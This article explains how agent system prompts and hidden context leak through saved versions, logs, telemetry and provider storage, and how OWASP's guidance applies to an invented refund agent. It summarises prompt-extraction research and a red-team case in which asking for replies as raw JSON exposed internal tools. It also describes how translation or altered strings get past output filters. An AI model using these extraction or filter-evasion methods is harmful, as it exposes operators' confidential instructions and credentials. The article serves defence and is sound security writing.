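# Leaks of agent system prompts through saving, errors and telemetry, and how to prevent them

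## What a system prompt is and where copies of it are made

A system prompt is the instructions that an operator, the company or person deploying a language model, gives the model before any user message. It sets the model's task, rules and tone, and users normally don't see it. When a customer types into a shop's support chat, the software assembles one long input for the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of such an input as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool output. The parts that the user doesn't see are called the hidden context. In 2026 the security non-profit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project) widened its category of system prompt leakage to cover all of the hidden context, as SecureFlag notes.

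An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result and continuing until it finishes the task. The agent configuration is the stored record that defines it. Anthropic's *Define your agent* lists the fields for agents that Anthropic hosts, including a name, a model, a `system` field for the system prompt, tools, and connections to outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, a standard for connecting tools to models). OpenAI's *Agents* calls the prompt field `instructions`, and OpenAI appends its text to its own base instructions. That record can also hold a `credential_id`, which points to a credential in a separate vault. Most of a configuration is short and structured, but people write the system prompt by hand as long free text, which can contain anything.

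A system prompt can include secrets, which are credentials that grant access to whoever holds them, such as passwords, access tokens, database connection strings and API keys (the passwords that one program presents to another). Microsoft (2026) reports seeing agents built with its Copilot Studio tool in which makers pasted keys, tokens and connection strings while developing or debugging, then left them there in production. These secrets were in topics and actions, the scripted parts of an agent, but makers could just as easily paste a key into a prompt.

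### A refund agent and what its prompt gives away

Take an invented example. An online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests, and the support manager maintains its system prompt in a web editor. The prompt is 6,000 characters long, roughly a thousand words. Nearly all of it concerns tone and procedure, but these lines stand in the middle:

> Approve refunds up to $200 yourself. Never tell the customer this limit.
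> Order records are at orders-db.shop.internal.
> If the refund tool fails, call the payments service with key pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) defines leakage as disclosure of the prompt itself or of information in it, such as a secret, a policy or how tools are connected. These are very different losses for the shop.

If the wording leaks, a competitor can copy the manager's work and a journalist can quote an awkward sentence, but nobody gains access to anything. Customers who learn about the $200 limit can exploit it for as long as the rule is in force. For example, someone with a $380 complaint can file two claims of $190. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which holds that the prompt itself should not count as a secret, describes a similar case in which the prompt of a bank's chatbot reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000.

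Anyone who finds a leaked key can use it to access the payments service directly, from any computer and without the agent, until the key stops being valid. Leaking the host name is worse than leaking the limit but not as bad as leaking the key, because the host name gives no access by itself but gives a target to an intruder already inside the network. The share of the prompt that leaks is therefore a poor measure of harm, since leaking the key's 21 characters is much worse than leaking the rest of the 6,000.

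### Two things that people call extraction

Engineers who build agent platforms use "extract the prompt" for an ordinary, authorized programming step. When the manager presses Save, the platform takes the `system` string out of the configuration to check its length, search it for credentials or add it to an index. Security researchers use "prompt extraction" to mean obtaining a system prompt without permission, so "reading out the prompt" is a clearer name for the platform's step.

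Nayan and colleagues study the best-known form of prompt extraction, in which an outsider reconstructs the system prompt from the model's answers. The reconstruction may be verbatim, nearly verbatim, or only equivalent in meaning. They distinguish extraction from prompt injection, which tries to override the application's instructions, and from jailbreaking, which tries to get around safety restrictions, although either technique can help with extraction. Their attacker has access only to a chat window. They explicitly treat the storage and delivery of the system prompt as trusted, and they exclude compromised infrastructure. This scope is reasonable for a study of chat attacks, but it leaves out every copy of the prompt that the platform itself makes.

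An outsider can look for a system prompt outside the chat window. *Just Ask* (2026) compares two versions of one coding agent's prompt, one that an attacking agent obtained through conversation and one obtained by decompiling the software package that users install. They differed in surface wording but had the same operational content. A hosted agent has no package to decompile, but its prompt may appear in API responses, version lists, search indexes and logs.

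This is how components that read the prompt end up helping outsiders extract it. Each component that receives the prompt stores a copy, if only for a moment, in a place with its own readers and retention period. The manager's edit permission protects the row in the configuration database but not the copy in the scanner's job queue. An outsider needs access to only the least protected of these places to get the complete, exact prompt, which is more useful than text coaxed out of the model that may be partly made up.

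Microsoft's Defender portal provides a real case of reading out. It gives security staff an inventory of agents that they can query to find risky configurations. According to Microsoft, the table behind it, AgentsInfo, has an `Instructions` column that holds each agent's system prompt, next to columns for its tools, owners, permissions and MCP servers. An intruder with a stolen analyst account could therefore use a single query to read the prompts of many agents, including ones that the analyst has no right to edit. Prompts can also leak without an intruder. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026) describes a chat platform whose server sent administrators' prompts to ordinary users as part of a list of available models.

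### What software records about itself

Several of the copies are in telemetry, the data that software sends out about its own running. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a widely used open standard for telemetry, covers logs, metrics and traces. A log is a timestamped message, such as "agent 41 saved". A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as an error rate, so it doesn't contain a prompt. A trace records the path of one request through all the services that handle it. It consists of spans, each covering one timed piece of work, such as a single database write.

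Spans carry attributes, which are named values. Most hold routine details, such as a server's port number, but an attribute can also hold long text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define an optional attribute for the system instructions on the span that records an agent's creation.

Many platforms also send usage events ("user opened the editor", "user saved an agent") to an analytics service, and exceptions to an error tracker. An exception is the signal a program raises when it cannot continue. The error tracker records each exception with data such as the request and the local variables at that moment. If the exception occurs while an agent is being saved, one of those variables holds the system prompt, so the tracker stores a copy of it.

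### One save, step by step

The support manager changes one sentence of the refund prompt and presses Save. The save path is every step from then until the platform confirms to the browser that the configuration is stored. The table lists these steps on a typical platform, along with the draft that exists before them and the usage event that follows. Designs differ, and the platform's owner decides how long many of the copies are kept.

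| Step | Copy that arises | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor and draft | Text in the browser tab, often with an autosaved draft in the browser or on the server | The manager, fellow editors, anyone using the same browser profile | The tab's life; a draft lasts until someone publishes or discards it |
| Request body | The configuration as structured text, readable again once a server decrypts it | The gateway and application servers, plus readers of any log that records request bodies | Moments in memory; the log's retention period otherwise |
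| Validation | The parsed configuration in memory; after a failure, sometimes an error message quoting the rejected value | The browser that receives the error; staff with access to logs or the error tracker | Seconds, or the error tracker's retention period |
| Reading out the prompt | The prompt as a bare string, detached from the record and its permissions | Every component that receives the string | Seconds in a variable; far longer in a queue or search index |
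| Scanner | The scanner's input, and findings that may include the matching text | Security staff; an outside vendor if the scanner is a hosted service | The scan itself; findings often stay for months |
| Database | The live record, its replicas and backups | Users with rights to the full record; database administrators | Until deletion, and longer in backups |
| Version history | An earlier prompt for every change | Whoever may list or restore versions | Usually as long as the agent exists |
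| Response to the client | The saved configuration, often in full | The manager's browser and its extensions, or the script that made the call | The page's life, or that of the script's log |
| Usage event | The agent's name and the time, sometimes the changed fields with old and new values | Product analysts and the analytics vendor | Often months or years |

The risk is easy to underestimate in two of these rows. One is the response to the client, which returns the prompt to whoever just sent it. That client may be a script rather than a person. When a request creates an agent at Anthropic, the response repeats the whole configuration, including the `system` field, and adds an ID and a version number. Anthropic's command-line example stores that entire response in a variable to extract the ID and version. On a build server that prints each command as it runs, a script like this would write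 the refund prompt into the build log, which every developer on the project can probably read.

Version history creates more copies. Anthropic creates a new version of an agent for each update that changes its configuration, and a client can fetch the full history. Suppose the manager pasted the payment key into version 3 and removed it in version 9. Versions 3 to 8 still contain it, so there are six copies in the history alone. Old versions can also remain in use. A coordinator, an agent that delegates work to other agents, keeps the versions of those agents that it had when someone last updated the coordinator. Archiving an agent prevents new sessions from starting, but existing ones continue.

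The Mintlify-hosted documentation for the chat platform LibreChat describes a similar arrangement. The full agent record contains the `instructions` and an array of previous versions, and reading it requires edit permission. Anyone who gains that permission can therefore see prompts that colleagues replaced long ago.

### One model call, step by step

Saving happens a few times a week, while model calls happen all day. For example, when a customer writes that a blender arrived broken, the platform loads the refund agent's configuration, puts the 6,000-character system prompt in front of the message and sends both to a model provider.

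The platform generally sends the system prompt again with each later call in the conversation. In OpenAI's interface, a developer can link a new request to the previous response, but OpenAI doesn't carry over the old instructions, so the platform has to supply them every time. The response object also has an `instructions` field, which OpenAI describes as the system or developer message that went into the model's context. An engineer who logs "only the model's responses" to debug bad answers may therefore be logging the system prompt without realizing it.

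OpenAI publishes how long it keeps each kind of data, and those figures fill in the provider's side of the next table.

| Step | Copy that arises | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the configuration | The prompt in the application's memory, often in a cache as well | Staff who run those servers | Minutes to hours, depending on the cache |
| Request to the provider | The prompt with the conversation; the provider's abuse-monitoring logs may include both | The provider, and any gateway on the way | Up to 30 days by default in OpenAI's abuse logs, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons |
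| Provider's prompt cache | Encrypted numbers that the model computed from the prompt, without the text itself | The provider's own machines | At most 24 hours at OpenAI |
| Stored response | The answer together with the `instructions` field | The platform, and holders of an API key that can retrieve the response | At least 30 days by default at OpenAI |
| Hosted agent and its sessions | The instructions in the agent record, and again in each session | Holders of an API key with access to them | Until deletion at OpenAI |
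| Trace of the call | Timings and settings, with the prompt if someone has switched that on | Engineers and the tracing vendor | The tracing service's retention period |
| Reply to the customer | Any part of the prompt that the model repeats | The customer | As long as the customer keeps it |

Hosted sessions shift more of the storage to the provider. In OpenAI's *Agents API*, a session is a durable instance of an agent, and OpenAI retains its state so that work can continue later. The service doesn't support zero data retention, in which a provider keeps customer content out of its logs and stored state, even if the agent's commands run on the shop's own computers.

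If the refund agent handles 300 conversations a day with four model calls in each, it makes 1,200 calls a day. Under a 30-day default, that means about 36,000 stored responses at any one time, each containing the full prompt, although the manager sees the prompt in only one text box.

Suppose the manager spots the payment key on a Friday and deletes the line. Saving the change removes the key from the live record, and new calls stop receiving it once the platform's cache has expired. But the key is still in the older versions, the backups, a month of stored responses, any session that began before Friday and kept the old instructions, and any logs and traces that recorded the prompt.

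## Decide what may stand in the prompt: the OWASP guidance

Keeping a damaging line out of a system prompt is much easier than finding and removing its copies from saved versions, backups and logs later, so the platform's operator needs a rule for what people may write in prompts. OWASP offers one in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on large language models (LLMs). The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells testing and monitoring tools for agents, notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline.

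### LLM07:2025, System Prompt Leakage

The 2025 edition gave system prompt leakage its own entry, LLM07. There, OWASP's central claim is that a system prompt is neither a secret nor a security control. If a leaked prompt does serious harm, the underlying cause is a design mistake, such as storing a credential in the prompt or letting the model decide who may do what. Hiding the wording corrects neither mistake, and OWASP expects attackers to work out many of the rules anyway by using the application and watching its answers. For example, if the refund agent pays a customer $150 at once but makes them wait for a colleague to approve a claim of $250, the customer can infer that the limit is somewhere between the two amounts.

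OWASP describes four kinds of information that a prompt can expose:

- Sensitive functionality, such as API keys, database credentials, user tokens and system architecture. Even the type of database helps an attacker who is planning SQL injection, which means smuggling database commands in through an input.
- Internal rules, such as the bank chatbot's daily transaction limit, or its $10,000 limit on loans.
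- Filtering criteria, such as an instruction to answer any question about another user with a fixed refusal.
- Permissions and roles, such as a line stating that administrators can modify user records. Attackers then know which kind of account to go after.

The bank example supports the central claim about design mistakes better than it supports keeping the limits hidden. OWASP says attackers who know the limits can exceed them, but that only works if the limits exist nowhere except in the prompt. If the bank's payment system rejects any transfer that would take the day's total above the $5,000 limit, a customer who has read the prompt still can't send $6,000.

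OWASP also gives two attack scenarios. In the first, the prompt contains credentials for a tool, like the refund agent's payment key, and an attacker who obtains the prompt uses them for other purposes. In the second, the prompt forbids offensive content, external links and code execution. The attacker reads these prohibitions, writes a prompt injection that gets around them, and runs code on the system remotely. Reading the prompt made this easier, but an attacker could have done the same by guessing well.

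OWASP advises developers to keep sensitive data out of the prompt and put it in systems that the model doesn't directly access. This data includes not only credentials but also database names, user roles and the application's permission structure. Controls such as authorization checks should run outside the model, in software that behaves the same way every time and that an auditor can inspect. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting them among several agents, each with the least privilege its task requires. The shop could have one agent that only looks up orders and another that can also request refunds.

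OWASP also recommends guardrails outside the model, meaning an independent system that inspects the output, because training a model not to reveal its prompt gives no guarantee. The remaining mitigation is to avoid relying on the prompt for strict control of behavior. OWASP even advises developers not to control the model's behavior through system prompts where they can avoid it. This makes more sense as advice about rules that cause harm when the model breaks them, since controlling behavior is what system prompts are for and a literal reading would leave almost nothing to write. If the refund agent forgets to apologize, by contrast, the shop loses very little, and code can't sensibly enforce an apology anyway.

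### LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure

OWASP (2026) released the next edition in August 2026. It renamed the entry Hidden Context Exposure and moved it to LLM08. In Respan's paraphrase, the entry covers the unauthorized extraction, inference or reconstruction of any hidden context. Besides the system prompt, that includes:

- developer instructions, which are further rules that the application's programmers add;
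- tool schemas, the structured descriptions from which the model learns each tool's name, purpose and parameters;
- policy text that the application retrieves from a knowledge base or a configuration store.

Given this wider scope, moving a sensitive line from the system prompt into a tool description does not solve the problem. In *Hidden Context Exposure*, a tutorial on a Taiwanese developer site, Eric (2026) tested whether the location matters. Eric put an invented policy containing three facts (a threshold, a routing code and the name of an archive queue) in one of four places: the system prompt, a block labeled as developer instructions, a retrieved note or a tool description. Eric then asked the open model Gemma 4 to reconstruct the policy, five times for each place. The model gave at least two of the three facts in 19 of the 20 attempts, and the one failure was with the tool description.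 When Eric asked only for a public summary, the model did not reveal any of the policy in any of 20 attempts.

Twenty attempts on one model are far too few to rank the four places, but they suggest that a label such as "developer instructions" doesn't prevent a leak. The test also shows how the output inspection that OWASP recommends can fail. The policy included a unique string, and a filter that looked for exactly that text would have missed nine of the 19 successful reconstructions, because the model had put backslashes into the string.

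The severity of an exposure depends on what the hidden context contains and how far the application relies on its secrecy. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates an exposure as informational if the context holds no secrets and no security-relevant logic. It rates an exposure as critical if an attacker can use exposed credentials, or the application's reliance on secrecy for authorization, to extract data on a large scale or gain higher privileges in a connected system. The refund agent's lines about tone are therefore informational, and the payment key is critical. The $200 limit probably belongs in between, because the shop depends on customers not knowing it, but each customer who finds out can take only modest sums.

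OWASP now describes hidden context exposure as an amplifier of other attacks. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) explains the accompanying diagram, which has three concentric rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers such as hidden context exposure in the middle and the final damage at the center. Attacks move inward, while defenders start at the center by deciding which kinds of damage they can't accept, then work outward. OWASP lists four risks that hidden context exposure often makes worse: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs) and improper output handling (passing a model's output to other software without checking it).

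If an attacker gets the refund agent to describe its tools, they may learn that one of them is `issue_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount and a reason. No credential has leaked, but the attacker can now hide an instruction in a complaint email that names the tool and fills in its parameters, instead of a vague request for money. SecureFlag describes a similar case and recommends exposing only the tools and parameters that each task needs, and keeping authorization requirements and role hints out of tool descriptions.

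The view that a leaked prompt amplifies other attacks fits rules and schemas better than keys, because someone with the payment key doesn't need a second attack. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) likewise treats leaked logic and schemas as making other attacks easier, and credentials in the context as a disclosure of sensitive information in their own right.

The new edition is slightly more permissive. OWASP's 2025 text rules out using the system prompt as a security control. The 2026 advice, according to an SC Media article that OWASP helped produce, is that hidden context shouldn't be the *sole* control for authorization or policy enforcement. An instruction such as "never discuss another customer's order" can therefore serve as a second layer, provided that code enforces the rule.

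LLM08 concerns what people get out of the model's context, so it's the wrong entry for the copies of a prompt that a platform writes to its own logs. Respan places logs and telemetry under sensitive information disclosure, LLM02, and OWASP's separate list of data-security risks has an entry for telemetry, DSGAI14. The LLM list's numbering has also changed. "LLM07" now means Misinformation, and "LLM08" used to mean Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, so an audit finding needs the year as well as the number. Checking the website may not help, because DeepStrike (2026), a security-testing company, found that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries in November 2026.

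### How much the ranking shows

Hidden context exposure is eighth of ten in OWASP's 2026 list, one place lower than system prompt leakage in 2025. Earlier editions ranked risks by practitioners' judgment alone. For 2026, ReversingLabs reports, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort them, and 6,639 (86%) had enough detail. The practitioners' vote still counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights so that one noisy year of data couldn't overturn the collective judgment.

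If OWASP applied the weights directly to positions in the list, a risk that voters put ninth and the incident data put second would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25 and finish around seventh. The data can move an entry by a place or two, but not to the top. Misinformation roughly fit this pattern. Voters placed it near the bottom and the incident data placed it near the top, and it finished seventh.

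Prompt injection, by contrast, stayed first, although it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that teams fight injection so hard, few clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if companies mostly kept such attacks to themselves, or if the attacks seldom did much damage.

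The same problem makes eighth place hard to interpret. Public vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that many people install. A shop that finds a payment key in its own agent's prompt will replace the key, and has little reason to file a public report. And if exposure amplifies other attacks, some of the incidents it contributed to have probably been recorded under those attacks. So the rank is poor evidence of how often prompts leak or how much harm follows. The advice to remove live keys from prompts is worth following even if leaks are rare, because doing so takes an engineer an hour or so and the possible loss is large.

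### Companies that claim their prompts as property

OWASP's position is uncomfortable for a company that has put months of work into a prompt. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI tool for medical professionals, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence claimed its prompt as a trade secret and alleged that a Pathway co-founder had repeatedly tried to trick the tool into revealing the full prompt "with exemplars" (the worked examples it contained). It also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to access the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), and added claims of computer fraud and breach of contract.

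The trade-secret claim interested lawyers most. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can still qualify if the model readily discloses them. Pathway argued in court that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret and that the federal computer-fraud statute doesn't apply to public websites.

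The case ended without an answer. The medical-network company Doximity bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity over similar conduct. In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit without prejudice, so it may bring the claims again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it planned to pursue them in the Doximity case instead. Doximity asked the judge in September 2025 to dismiss that case, and the two sides were still trading accusations in November, according to the headlines in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

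Other companies publish their prompts. Anthropic began doing so for its Claude apps in August 2024. xAI put the prompts of its chatbot Grok on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit had made Grok bring up South African politics in unrelated conversations. Both companies evidently concluded that they could run a large service with public prompts. They also sell access to models that cost a lot to train, so a competitor who copies the prompt gets very little of the product. A company whose product is mostly a careful prompt on top of someone else's model has more to lose from disclosure.

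OpenEvidence and OWASP mean different things by "secret", so they disagree less than they seem to. OWASP advises engineers to design systems so that nothing breaks when someone reads the prompt. OpenEvidence claims a right to compensation after someone has read it. A company can hold both positions, and it may have to for the prompt's wording. Code can enforce a limit or use a key without the model seeing either, but the model has to read the instructions and worked examples to follow them. If those are valuable, the company has to rely on access control, terms of use and the courts to protect them.

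A company that may want to go to court over its prompts should be careful about how it records its decisions, though. An internal document describing the prompts as "public" would be awkward evidence in a case that depends on whether the company took reasonable measures to keep them secret. The company could instead write "we design as if our prompts will leak", which describes the same engineering without giving up the claim that the prompts are secret.

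### Sorting the refund prompt line by line

OWASP gives principles, and the support manager has 6,000 characters of text. To get from one to the other, a reviewer can go through the prompt line by line and ask what a stranger who read the line could do with it. Four questions, in this order, settle most cases:

1. Could a reader use the line to log in somewhere or call a service? If so, move the credential to a secrets store, a service that holds credentials and releases them only to approved programs. Then cancel the old credential, because the prompt's earlier versions still contain it.
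2. Would the shop lose money or expose data if a customer knew the line, or if the model ignored it? If so, move the rule into code.
3. Does the model need the line to do its job? If not, delete it, or move it to the settings of whichever tool does need it.
4. Is anything left? Keep it, and assume that customers will read it some day.

The second question covers ignoring a rule as well as knowing it, because prompt injection can make the model ignore it. A rule can be harmless to publish and still be unsafe to leave to the model to enforce. Here are the refund agent's three risky lines again, with some ordinary ones from the same prompt.

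| Line in the prompt | What a reader could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Apologize once, then offer a solution. | Copy the shop's tone | Keep |
| Ask for the order number before you look anything up. | Nothing, since every customer sees this happen | Keep |
| Never discuss another customer's order. | Guess that the agent can see other orders, and try to talk it into showing them | Keep as guidance, and have the order tool check who owns each order |
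| Approve refunds up to $200 yourself. Never tell the customer this limit. | Split a large claim into smaller ones | Move to code |
| Order records are at orders-db.shop.internal. | Aim at that server after breaking into the network | Move to the order tool's settings |
| If the refund tool fails, call the payments service with this key. | Use the payments service directly | Move the key to the secrets store and delete the instruction |

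Moving the key in the last line to a secrets store fixes the leak, but if the agent can still call the payments service when the refund tool fails, it can bypass every check in that tool. An attacker would only need to make the tool fail, or convince the model that it had. So the instruction to make that call has to be removed as well. If a payment needs a second try, the refund service makes it, using a key that it fetches from the secrets store itself.

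Moving the limit into code takes some thought too. A rule that rejects any single refund above $200 would do nothing about the customer who splits a $380 complaint into two claims of $190. The refund service has to add up what it has already paid:

```
paid = automatic refunds to this customer in the last 30 days
if paid + amount <= 200:
    pay now
else:
    send the request to a team lead
```

The first claim brings the total to $190, so the service pays it. The second would bring the total to $380, so the service sends it to a team lead. If both claims arrive at the same time, the service could read a total of zero for each, so it should lock the customer's record while it checks and pays. It should also take the customer's identity from the login session, because someone may have manipulated the model into passing on a false one.

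The service's reply to the agent also becomes part of the hidden context, so a reply of "refused, $200 limit exceeded" would put the limit back there. A reply of "paid" or "under review" is enough for the agent to do its job.

With these changes in place, the middle of the prompt can read like this:

> To request a refund, call issue_refund with the order number, the amount and the reason.
> The refund service decides whether to pay now or send the request to a colleague for review. Tell the customer which happened, and don't promise a refund before the service has replied.
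> If the refund tool fails, apologize, open a support ticket and tell the customer that a colleague will contact them.

The rule against mentioning the limit is gone, because the agent no longer knows the limit. Customers can still find it by trial and error, and dishonest ones can still make false claims below it. But such a customer can get at most $200 in automatic refunds in any 30 days, however persuasive they are with the model. Any further reduction in that loss should come from ordinary fraud checks in the refund service.

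Moving the limit into the refund service makes it harder for the support manager to change. The manager used to be able to raise it before a holiday by editing a sentence in the prompt. Now the manager will have to file a request and wait, unless the engineers build a settings page with its own permissions and a record of changes. The page is worth building early, because delays like this lead people to put rules back into the prompt.

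Some instructions need to be split between code and the prompt. Suppose the prompt also tells the agent to offer a 10% voucher to customers who threaten to leave. Customers who learn of this rule will start threatening to leave, but it can't move entirely into code because only the model can judge whether a customer is making that threat. The shop can have the voucher service limit each customer to one voucher a year and keep the part that needs judgment in the prompt. If the shop would still be embarrassed to see that sentence on its help page, it should probably drop the practice, since it can't rely on keeping the sentence secret.

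Since OWASP's 2026 entry covers all hidden context, the same questions apply to tool descriptions and to any documents the agent can retrieve. The documents are easy to overlook because nobody wrote them for the agent. If the shop connects its whole staff handbook so that the agent can look up the returns policy, the agent may also retrieve the rule against investigating claims under $30. It is safer to give the agent a separate collection containing only documents the shop would be willing to show a customer.

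## Estimate what users can extract by conversation

OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover hidden context, SC Media reports. The value of every other protection depends on how much of the prompt users can extract by chatting. Securing backups and logs protects very little if any customer can get the whole prompt this way, but it matters more if customers can get only fragments, because a complete copy in a log would then reveal much more than the chat does. Published experiments mostly support the view that customers can get only fragments, although the best-known result of 2026 appears to support the view that they can get the whole prompt.

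### A 100% success rate and what it measured

*Just Ask* tested whether a coding agent could work out for itself how to extract system prompts from other models. The attacking agent has 28 techniques. Half are single messages, such as posing as an auditor or asking for a translation, and half are longer conversations that, for example, start with small requests and build up. The researchers wrote the techniques by hand, and the agent learns which ones to use on a given target. It scores each technique as follows and picks the highest:

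```
score = average success so far
        + √2 × √( ln(all attempts) / attempts with this technique )
```

The second term favors techniques that the agent has rarely tried. After ten attempts in total, it is 2.15 for a technique tried once and 0.96 for one tried five times, so the agent doesn't keep repeating a technique that fails.

The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 models, which it reached through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many providers. It succeeded on all 41, and for 33 of them, a single request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough.

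The researchers had no real prompt to compare with for most of these models, so they defined success as agreement between attempts. They turned each extracted text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They averaged the similarity between repeated attempts with one technique and the similarity between different techniques, and counted an average of 0.7 or more as a success. The success rate falls to 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and to 46% with 0.85.

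Agreement between answers is fairly weak evidence of extraction. In the paper's worked example, two answers describe an assistant that is helpful, honest and declines harmful requests, and they score 0.89. Almost any assistant would describe itself like this, whatever its prompt. By the researchers' grading, 28 of the 41 extractions contained little more than a basic identity and generic principles, 12 contained detailed rules, and one (from xAI's Grok) contained verbatim text. Some of the models may not even have had a hidden prompt, because a model behind a plain API often receives only the instructions that the caller sends. Stable answers can also be false. Six models kept naming the wrong company as their developer, whichever technique the agent used.

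The results that the researchers could check are more worrying. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code disclosed nearly 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its own instructions on request. Two other coding agents have public source code, so the researchers could compare the extracted text with the real prompts. The similarity reached 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Users can therefore recover a good deal of a real agent's prompt by conversation, but the amount varies widely, and operators can learn almost nothing about it from the 100% figure.

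### Longer prompts and less visible output

In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured extraction from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, against 150 prompts that they already had. The prompts covered five levels of complexity, from role-play instructions of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An existing attack did steadily worse as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also did worse when a script removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer, as many products do.

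The researchers then attacked six agents that operate a phone, a browser or a PC. They put their requests in the visible text of a web page and could see only what the agent typed in response. They counted how many of the system prompt's key terms they recovered, such as tool names, domain concepts and constraints. They tried five existing attacks on each agent, and 24 of the 30 combinations recovered no key terms.

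The researchers' own attack, ExtraHerO, did better. It starts from an outline of a typical system prompt, fills in one part at a time, and uses each answer to decide what to ask next. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms from the six agents, and 31% on average from the chatbot. In one example the chatbot was an inventory bot that checks expected demand when stock falls below 10 units. ExtraHerO recovered that threshold and all three tools, but it also added responsibilities, such as regulatory compliance, that are not in the real prompt. A similar attack on the refund agent might produce the $200 limit along with several invented rules, and the attacker would have to test them to learn which were real.

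The headline numbers make these findings look more at odds with *Just Ask* than they are. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of success, since two vague answers can agree with each other without naming a single tool. The targets differed too. *Just Ask* read complete text replies from models that mostly had short prompts or perhaps none, while Li and colleagues used long prompts and hid part of the output. Both papers found that an attacker who adapts to the answers gets something from every target. Neither tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at refusing.

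Restricting the output helps only if it covers everything the model writes. Praetorian's *Exploiting LLM Write Primitives* describes an administrative assistant that could reply in chat only with fixed templates. The model still wrote the values in form fields, and the testers extracted the system prompt through them. The refund agent would have the same gap if the reason it gives in a refund request later appeared in the customer's confirmation email.

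### Exact wording and recovered meaning

The payment key in the refund prompt is useless to a thief unless all 21 characters are right, but the $200 limit is just as useful when translated into French or paraphrased as "small refunds go through automatically, up to about two hundred". A leak test therefore has to look for the key's exact text and for the limit's meaning in any wording.

Measures based on shared words are a poor test of whether two texts mean the same thing. Li and colleagues give the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A version telling the agent to *refuse* these tasks scores 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A reworded version with the same meaning scores 27.

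*PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025) scored the same attacks in two ways. The first counts a success when a reply reproduces more than 90% of the prompt's words in order. The second uses another language model to judge whether the reply is a paraphrase that keeps the prompt's full meaning. Polite requests to GPT-5-mini without any defense succeeded 0% of the time by the first measure and 54% by the second. An engineer who tested only for copied text would have concluded that this model didn't leak.

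The gap is sometimes smaller. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) labeled 200 outputs from agent pipelines by hand. Of these, 100 disclosed sensitive content, and exact matching caught 88 of them. How much exact matching misses presumably depends on whether a model tends to quote its context or describe it.

Output filters that search for exact text have the same weakness. Jawad and Brunel tested one that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. They used 59 attacks from Raccoon, a public collection, on GPT-4.1-mini, and the filter cut the success rate, judged by meaning, from 59% to 3%. When the same attacks also asked for the answer in another language, the filter only cut success from 59% to 48%, because a translation shares hardly any five-word sequences with the original. A filter that searches for the payment key would still work on translated replies,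 since the key is the same in every language. But it would miss a key with extra characters in it, as happened with the backslashes in Eric's test.

### A support assistant that kept its prompt and leaked the rest

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a red-team exercise (an authorized attack to find weaknesses) in which the security company Quarkslab targeted a client's customer support assistant in a pre-production environment. The testers' first 129 attempts asked the assistant about itself in a dozen different ways, and all failed.

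The testers then switched to asking an ordinary support question and requesting the answer as raw JSON, a text format for structured data. Attempt 131 produced the first leak. After more than 200 attempts, they still didn't have the system prompt, but they knew that the assistant consisted of a router and several agents, which tools it called and with what values, and what its safety classifier returned. They had also obtained procedures meant only for the client's support staff.

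The assistant's guardrail was an instruction in its system prompt, and El Yadini explains that such a guardrail applies to the question, not the answer. A question about an insurance claim is harmless, so the model did not refuse it and copied everything it had received from its tools into the reply. In the replica that Quarkslab built to demonstrate the attack, the server passed the model's output to the customer unchanged. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix.

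But a filter that only looked for sentences from the system prompt would probably have missed most of this material, because it came from tools and documents. It would be better for the server to reject any reply that contains structured data or internal field names. Better still, the tools could return only what the customer is allowed to see, so that the model has nothing else to copy.

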